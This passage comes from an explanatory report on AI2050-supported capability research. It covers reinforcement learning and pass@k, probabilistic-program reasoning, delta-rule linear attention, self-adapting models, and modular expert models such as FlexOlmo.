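They first trained their four-billion-parameter model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model about 170 times its size. This raised its score on the proof test IMO-ProofBench from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 40.0%. On a second test, ProofBench, imitation raised the score from 19.5% to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to 44.9%. Imitation also led the model to copy the look of long proofs, and it sometimes wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when it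 was wrong. Reinforcement learning shortened its answers again. With a procedure that combines several attempts and uses about 22 times as many tokens, the small model scored 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench, close to DeepSeek-Math-V2's 57.9%.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

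pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem that it nearly always gets wrong.

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but lower the share it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the untrained model solves each 2% of the time. On average, it solves 2% of the problems with one attempt at each and 87% with 100. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, those averages become 30% and 50%.

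Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of competition problems, training raised the share that a seven-billion-parameter model solved in a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original model's success, because when Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on six of the hardest problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for five of them.

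Their explanation is that training can reward only answers the model happens to produce. Nearly all text that the original model would never write is nonsense, so random exploration rarely finds a new method, and training concentrates on the methods that already work. Imitating a stronger model does not have this limit, and in their experiments it raised the success rate regardless of how many attempts the model had.

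There is stronger evidence that training doesn't help models solve new problems than that it makes them lose the ability to solve old ones. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% before training, and three of the six did slightly better than before. They used fairly small open models and did not settle whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what it could do at the start.

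The gain in reliability is useful in any case. Someone who asks a question once benefits from the rise from 10% to 28%, and 256 attempts don't help a person who can't tell which one is right. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability and don't claim that it measures usefulness.

Wu and colleagues tested the objection more directly, using problems that their original model had failed in all 256 attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per attempt, their trained model solved nearly 35% of these problems within 16 attempts. The larger token allowance does not obviously explain this, since 16 such attempts use about as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000 tokens each. But the original model solved 20% of the same problems once it too used summaries, so failing 256 times had not shown that a problem was beyond it. And 16 attempts is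 far fewer than Yue's original models needed to catch up.

A newer paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, in which problems are arranged by difficulty. This could work in principle because practice on moderately hard problems may raise the model's success rate on very hard ones from nearly zero to a level where it occasionally earns a reward and can learn from them.

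For long arguments, greater reliability is hard to distinguish from new ability. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed about 8% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it had almost no chance of completing the proof. Yue and colleagues accept a version of this point when they note that random typing would also find a solution eventually.

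This matters for the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Results like this rule out the broad reading of the objection, that AI systems can only repeat reasoning that people have already published. They do not settle the narrow reading, which would require giving the same model the same problem before and after reinforcement learning, with equal computation. But if the original model would need a billion years of attempts to find such a proof, it matters little whether the proof was in some sense already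 there.

### Tenenbaum: reasoning with a program

Kumar's methods need a way to grade answers, but many everyday questions, such as how good a player is after two wins and one loss, have no answer key. The sensible response to such questions is a degree of belief that changes with the evidence.

Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at MIT and a 2023 senior fellow. AI2050 lists his project under Capabilities. According to Schmidt Sciences (*Josh Tenenbaum*), the project aims for AI that is as broadly useful as today's language models but "more genuinely intelligent—and intelligible". Such AI should learn new concepts from very little data, reason about them robustly and fit them into a lasting model of the world. Tenenbaum plans to combine neural networks with probabilistic programs, which he and others have long used to model human thought.

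A probabilistic program uses random choices to describe how the facts might have come about. A very small one could make a player strong or weak with equal probability, then have strong players win 80% of their matches and weak ones 30%. To estimate whether a player who has won twice is strong, a computer can run the program 1,000 times and keep only the runs with two wins. The player is strong in about 500 runs, of which about 320 remain, and weak in about 500, of which about 45 remain. The probability that the player is strong is therefore 320/365, or about 88%.

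If the player then loses a third match, the same calculation gives 67%. If she had pulled a muscle before that match, and an injury halves anyone's chance of winning, the defeat is much less informative and the probability is 83%. The program handles this consistently because each fact enters the calculation once, in a definite place. But someone had to add injuries to the program first. The main weakness of such models has been that a handwritten program covers only what its author thought of, while a person can take account of a pulled muscle, a broken oar or an energy drink without any preparation.

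*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a supported paper, describes a system in which a language model writes the program when the question arrives. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, first translates the reported facts and the questions into code. It then writes down relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which. It drafts this part eight times, and the system keeps the draft the model rates best. Finally, the model writes the full program, and the computer draws the conclusions by discarding runs, as in the example above.

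They tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story reported a few results and came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a given match, and the outcome of future matches. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale, which let them express doubt. In the first experiment, 78 participants read a detailed account of how strength and effort affect the result. In the second, 80 participants got only a brief description and had to fill in the rest. The third experiment had 20 participants and added remarks written by other people, such as a comment that one athlete had just taken an energy drink.

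In all three experiments, the programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other half. For comparison, Wong and colleagues had the same Llama model answer the questions itself, either directly or after reasoning in writing. These answers were usually further from the human ones, most of all in the third experiment, though the two approaches did about equally well in the biathlon. On its own, the language model often gave too much weight to surprising results. For example, it might rate a fast runner below a slower one after a single defeat, even when all the other results suggested the opposite.

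The comparison favors the programs somewhat. For each sport, Llama saw worked examples of programs for the other two before writing its own, while the version that answered directly got only the instructions and the story. Llama 3.1 was also not a specialized reasoning model like those Kumar trains, and Wong and colleagues say that such models would probably do better on these tasks. Agreeing with people is also a different goal from being right, although the handwritten programs provide some check on correctness in the first two experiments.

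### Does the approach scale?

The third experiment is the best evidence that the method can go beyond what a programmer foresaw, but it was small. It used nine stories, and Wong and colleagues selected the added remarks from 81, keeping single sentences about one athlete. Even so, the system at first could not handle remarks saying, for example, that an athlete was fast until he rolled his ankle in the fourth match. It could do so only after the researchers added a before-and-after example to its instructions. The system could rearrange concepts from its examples but struggled to invent new ones.

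A second difficulty is the amount of computation required. The method discards most runs when the facts are unusual. If a story includes ten results that each had a 50% chance, it keeps only about one run in 1,000. The method was so slow that Wong and colleagues had to halve the number of samples in their third experiment. Faster algorithms exist, but exact reasoning about probabilities is intractable in general, so a program about a whole hospital or economy would need cruder approximations than one about a canoe race.

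Better language models should write better programs and also answer better without them, and Wong and colleagues leave open which improvement will be larger. The strongest remaining argument for the programs may be that people can read them. If a conclusion looks wrong, a person can find the line where an energy drink increases pulling strength by 30%, change it and run the program again.

The experiment tested only part of Tenenbaum's aim of learning from little data. The system drew sensible conclusions from three or four match results, but it relied on a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and it kept nothing from one story to the next. Lasting concepts and a lifelong model of the world are still goals of the project.

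### Schölkopf: causal world models

Bernhard Schölkopf's fellowship project, Causal World Models, addresses a limit of learning by observation alone. A system that has only learned which things occur together may predict well and still be wrong about what an action will do. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. According to ELLIS, Schölkopf plans to combine Transformers with causal representation learning, which tries to identify, from raw data such as images, the underlying quantities that influence one another. The models are meant to simulate actions, reason about the effects of interventions and help scientists make discoveries. Schölkopf received the award in October 2026, and the project has no results yet.

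## Efficiency and continual learning: the work of Yoon Kim, Luke Zettlemoyer and Tri Dao

Kumar's group kept each chain of reasoning to 16,000 tokens because training on much longer chains takes so much computation. For long texts, much of that computation comes from attention, the component of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Yoon Kim of MIT, a 2024 early career fellow, is looking for architectures that need less computation. Schmidt Sciences' *Yoon Kim* lists the expected benefits as handling longer texts, running models on a person's own device, and using less energy. AI2050 files his project and those of Luke Zettlemoyer and Tri Dao under Capabilities, its label for hard problem 1.

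### Kim: a memory of fixed size

For each token, a Transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token t, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and takes an average of the values, weighted by how well the keys match:

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ)vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ)

A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to store every key and value, which takes more memory as the text gets longer.

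Linear attention drops the exponential and the denominator. The output is then Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·qₜ), and because the query is the same in every term, one can take it out of the sum:

oₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

S is a square table of numbers whose size never changes. The model adds each token to S and can then discard the token, so ten times the text takes only ten times as much computation. But S can fill up. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere. Plain addition also never removes old information from S.

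The delta rule corrects the memory instead of only adding to it. The model first looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key, then changes the memory by the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

Suppose a key of length 1 holds the value 3, and the text then changes that value to 5, as when a program reassigns a variable. Plain addition makes the memory return 3 + 5 = 8. With β = 1, the delta rule makes it return 3 − (3 − 5) = 5. The model calculates β from the current token, and a β of 0.5 would give 4. The update leaves another key's value unchanged only if that key is perpendicular to this one. If their dot product is 0.5, the correction of 2 also shifts the other key's value by 1.

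This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖², with β as the step size, so the model in effect trains its memory as it processes text. The rule dates from 1960, and other researchers used it in a Transformer called DeltaNet in 2021. But their training method processed text one token at a time, which wastes hardware built to do many calculations at once. Kim and his coauthors solved this problem in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) by finding a compact way to write the combined effect of many corrections. This lets a computer process a chunk of 64 or 128 tokens together, without building the memory for each token in between.

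They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six common-sense tests and accuracy on three tests of finding information in web pages (SWDE), short passages (SQuAD) and PDF documents (FDA).

| Model | Common sense | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.9 | 66.6 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| DeltaNet | 51.6 | 49.5 | 37.4 | 17.2 |
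| DeltaNet with two layers of full attention | 51.8 | 71.0 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

DeltaNet matched the Transformer on common-sense tests but did much worse on two of the three retrieval tests, as one would expect from a memory that cannot hold everything. A version with two layers of full attention made up the loss. At three billion parameters, the pure DeltaNet averaged 59.8% on a wider set of tests, compared with 62.3% for a Transformer trained the same way.

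The delta rule also corrects only one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate that can shrink the whole memory at any step. (Kim is not an author.) Average accuracy on six retrieval tests rose from 26.2% to 30.6%, still short of a Transformer's 37.0%. Two mixed models that also used attention over a window of recent tokens scored 39.0% and 40.1%. Combining attention with layers that need less compute is now common practice, and the paper cites the large model MiniMax-01 as an example. The evidence favors replacing most of a model's attention rather than all of it.

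The acknowledgments of *PaTH Attention* (2025) name AI2050 as a supporter, unlike those of the 2024 DeltaNet paper, also from Kim's group. Both papers use the delta rule, but PaTH keeps full attention, so its compute grows quadratically with sequence length. Most language models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends only on the distance between two tokens. PaTH instead multiplies in one matrix for each token between them, so the result depends on what those tokens are. These matrices have the same form as DeltaNet's corrections.

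This helps a model keep track of things that change. In one test, the model reads a series of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit (a 0 or a 1), and has to give the bit most recently written. When 98% of the instructions were "ignore", a small Transformer with the usual rotations got 40.3% wrong, and one with PaTH got 0.0001% wrong. The benefits for ordinary language were smaller. In models with 760 million parameters, PaTH raised the average score on common-sense tests from 52.7% to 54.2%. On documents of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, the PaTH model scored 18.7% on a set of long-text tasks where the standard model scored zero.

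PaTH runs somewhat slower than standard attention, so it does not directly serve the project's goal of cheaper models. It might help indirectly if it allowed a smaller model to perform as well as a larger one. Converting existing models to PaTH had mixed results. The seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved from 18.1% to 21.9% on a test of applying theorems but fell from 82.3% to 77.4% on a programming test.

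### Teaching a model something new

DeltaNet's memory lasts only while it processes a given text. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a document it processes today has no effect on its output tomorrow unless someone supplies the document again. Continual learning means learning new things after initial training without losing earlier learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the same parameters store many skills and facts, and gradient descent adjusts them to fit new data without preserving what they already store.

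*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which Kim coauthored, tries to solve the first half of this problem, getting new facts into a model. In this method, a model writes its own study notes. Given a passage, it lists facts that follow from the text and is then fine-tuned on the passage and the notes. The updated model answers questions without seeing the passage, and its accuracy determines the reward. Reinforcement learning therefore favors notes that are useful to learn from, whether or not they would look good to a person.

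For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes. Zweiger and colleagues tried every set three times, kept the best for each passage, and trained the model to write notes like those. They did this twice. The table shows the percentage of 974 questions about 200 new passages that a seven-billion-parameter model answered correctly when it learned each passage separately and when it learned all 200 together.

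| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from the notes alone, before reinforcement learning, which added only 2.8 of the 11.1 points. The small model beat GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, by only seven questions in the first column and by a clearer margin in the second.

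The method also worked on visual puzzles that give only a few examples of a rule. The model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But there were only eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

They then tested forgetting by giving the model eight passages one at a time, updating it after each and retesting it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, but it did not collapse. The training had not rewarded the model for remembering, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing drops in performance on earlier tasks. Their method lets a model learn new facts from little text, but it does not yet achieve continual learning.

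The method also needs a lot of computation. Each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because this means fine-tuning and testing a model. One round for 50 passages required 750 such trials and about six hours on two high-end processors. Every passage also needs questions with known answers. For a handful of documents, it is much easier to include the text in the model's prompt, and the model could understand these passages well that way. Neither AI2050 nor Schmidt Sciences appears among the paper's funders.

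### Zettlemoyer: separate modules

One way to protect old knowledge is to store new knowledge in separate parameters and leave the existing ones unchanged. Zettlemoyer, a professor at the University of Washington and a research director at Meta, became a senior fellow in 2025. His project challenges the assumption that one very large model, trained centrally on all available data, will always do best. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Luke Zettlemoyer*, breaking up this "monolith" could improve performance, make development more open and allow more responsible use of data.

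Zettlemoyer had already helped build such a system. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. An organization that cannot share its data, such as a hospital, downloads this model and adds a second copy of its feedforward layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. The organization trains this copy, called an expert, on its own data and keeps all the other parameters frozen. Experts trained in different places therefore learn to work with the same public model and, through it, with each other.

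The combined model holds the experts side by side. Each expert has a list of numbers that represents its subject matter, initially an average over the owner's documents. A router compares each token with these lists and sends it to the experts that match best. An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its list deleted, which requires no retraining. This also removes the influence of the owner's data, since no other expert learned from it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

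They first joined the public model to experts on mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Best earlier method of merging | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| One model, all data, about the same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| One model, all data, about twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

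Keeping the data apart cost 3.7 points compared with training one model on all of it, and the largest loss was in code. With equal computation, though, FlexOlmo did slightly better than central training. In a larger version with seven experts, the average rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. (That is a relative gain of about 24%, well below the 41% in the paper's abstract.)

The larger version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, so it takes considerably more computation to run than the seven-billion-parameter model it started from. Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and ten attempts to continue each one. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly and the mathematics expert on its own reproduced 1.6%, compared with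 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. For sensitive data, they recommend training methods that mathematically limit what a model can reveal about any one record. Their "closed" datasets were mostly stand-ins collected from public sources, so the experiment did not test real hospital or company records.

*FlexOlmo* counts as a supported paper because its acknowledgments credit AI2050 with supporting Pang Wei Koh, one of Zettlemoyer's coauthors. It appeared in July 2025, four months before Schmidt Sciences announced Zettlemoyer's own award, so it counts as work from before his fellowship.

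*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. Four of its six authors had also worked on FlexOlmo, though Zettlemoyer was not one of the six. The team found that FlexOlmo's recipe of freezing everything except the expert did not work in these stages. An expert on using software tools, for example, scored 20.3% with the shared layers frozen and 46.4% when the layers that read and write tokens were also trained. The team therefore let some shared layers change during training and averaged the different versions afterward.

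Their combined model, with experts on mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall. Training one model on the new subjects in sequence gave 45.3, and repeating the later stages of training on everything gave 50.5. When they replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other score fell by more than half a point. Replacing an expert in this way is much closer to continual learning than rewriting shared parameters is. However, the combined model's score for ordinary conversation fell to 38.7, from 48.9 before the experts were added, compared with 43.2 after full retraining.

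Training separate experts avoids more retraining as the number of subjects grows. A developer who adds ten subjects one at a time and retrains on all of them each time needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of training on a subject. With separate experts, the developer needs ten, plus brief training of the router. But the model gets larger with every expert, and a developer who wants a better base model has to train all the experts again.

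*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Zettlemoyer coauthored, describes a looser version of the idea. The team asked 236 researchers for language models they had trained, received 61, and tried 14 ways of combining up to 32 of them. The best combinations scored about 17% higher on average than Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with more than twice as many parameters as all 32 together. Methods that only choose which model should answer sometimes got worse as the pool grew, because there were more wrong choices to make. The three best methods all trained the contributed models further rather than just connecting them. Some combinations took more computation than running Llama 3.1 405B once. The models used for comparison were mostly from 2024, so the result does not show that such a collection could match the best models of 2026.

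### Dao: learning by experiment

Tri Dao of Princeton, a 2025 early career fellow, is known for two ways of making models faster. FlashAttention gives exactly the same result as standard attention, but reorders the calculation into small blocks that fit into a processor's fastest memory, so the processor doesn't have to write the full table of comparisons to slower memory and read it back. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the input's length. Mamba, which Dao developed with Albert Gu, avoids that growth by using a memory of fixed size that fades at a rate depending on the input. But in Yang, Wang and colleagues' tests of 1.3-billion-parameter models, Mamba found 6.2% of the requested facts in PDF documents, while a Transformer found 27.4%.

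Both predate Dao's fellowship project, which is about a shortage of data. Fields such as advanced engineering have few experts and few worked examples for AI to imitate. Schmidt Sciences' *Tri Dao* describes AI that instead proposes solutions and learns from the results of running them through a compiler or a simulator. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and reports certain errors.) The project also includes new architectures that can take in an entire technical system at once, which would need efficient processing of long inputs.

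The principle is similar to Kumar's reinforcement learning, but nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. A person can ask for a faster program without knowing what the fastest one looks like, since a computer can check the output and time it. This requires fewer human examples but more computation. If a simulation takes an hour, 1,000 attempts take about six weeks on one machine. The feedback is also only as good as the simulator. If the simulator ignores wind, a model trained in it to design bridges won't learn to make them withstand wind.

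### What each approach saves

These projects all aim at efficiency, but they economize on different things, and most of them pay for it with something else.

| Approach | What it saves | What it costs | Where it loses accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Computation and memory on long texts | Room to store details | Finding exact facts in a text |
| Self-written notes | Text needed to learn a fact | Computation for trial updates | Facts from earlier updates |
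| FlexOlmo | Pooling data; retraining when an owner leaves | More parameters in use for each token | Code, compared with central training |
| Separate experts in later training | Retraining when one skill changes | A larger model with every new skill | Code and conversation, compared with full retraining |
| FlashAttention | Time spent moving data | Specialized software | None |

Which saving matters more depends on how people use the model. A company that answers millions of questions a day spends heavily on running its model, so FlexOlmo's extra parameters could soon cost more than the company saved on retraining. A group of hospitals that handles far fewer questions and cannot legally pool its records might find the extra running cost worthwhile.

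Some of the savings could in principle be combined in one model, because DeltaNet replaces attention layers, while FlexOlmo's experts are copies of the feedforward layers. The difficulty would probably arise in later training, where Morrison and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked only when the attention layers could change as well. They could average the different versions of ordinary attention layers with little loss, but it is not yet known whether that would work for layers that use the delta rule.
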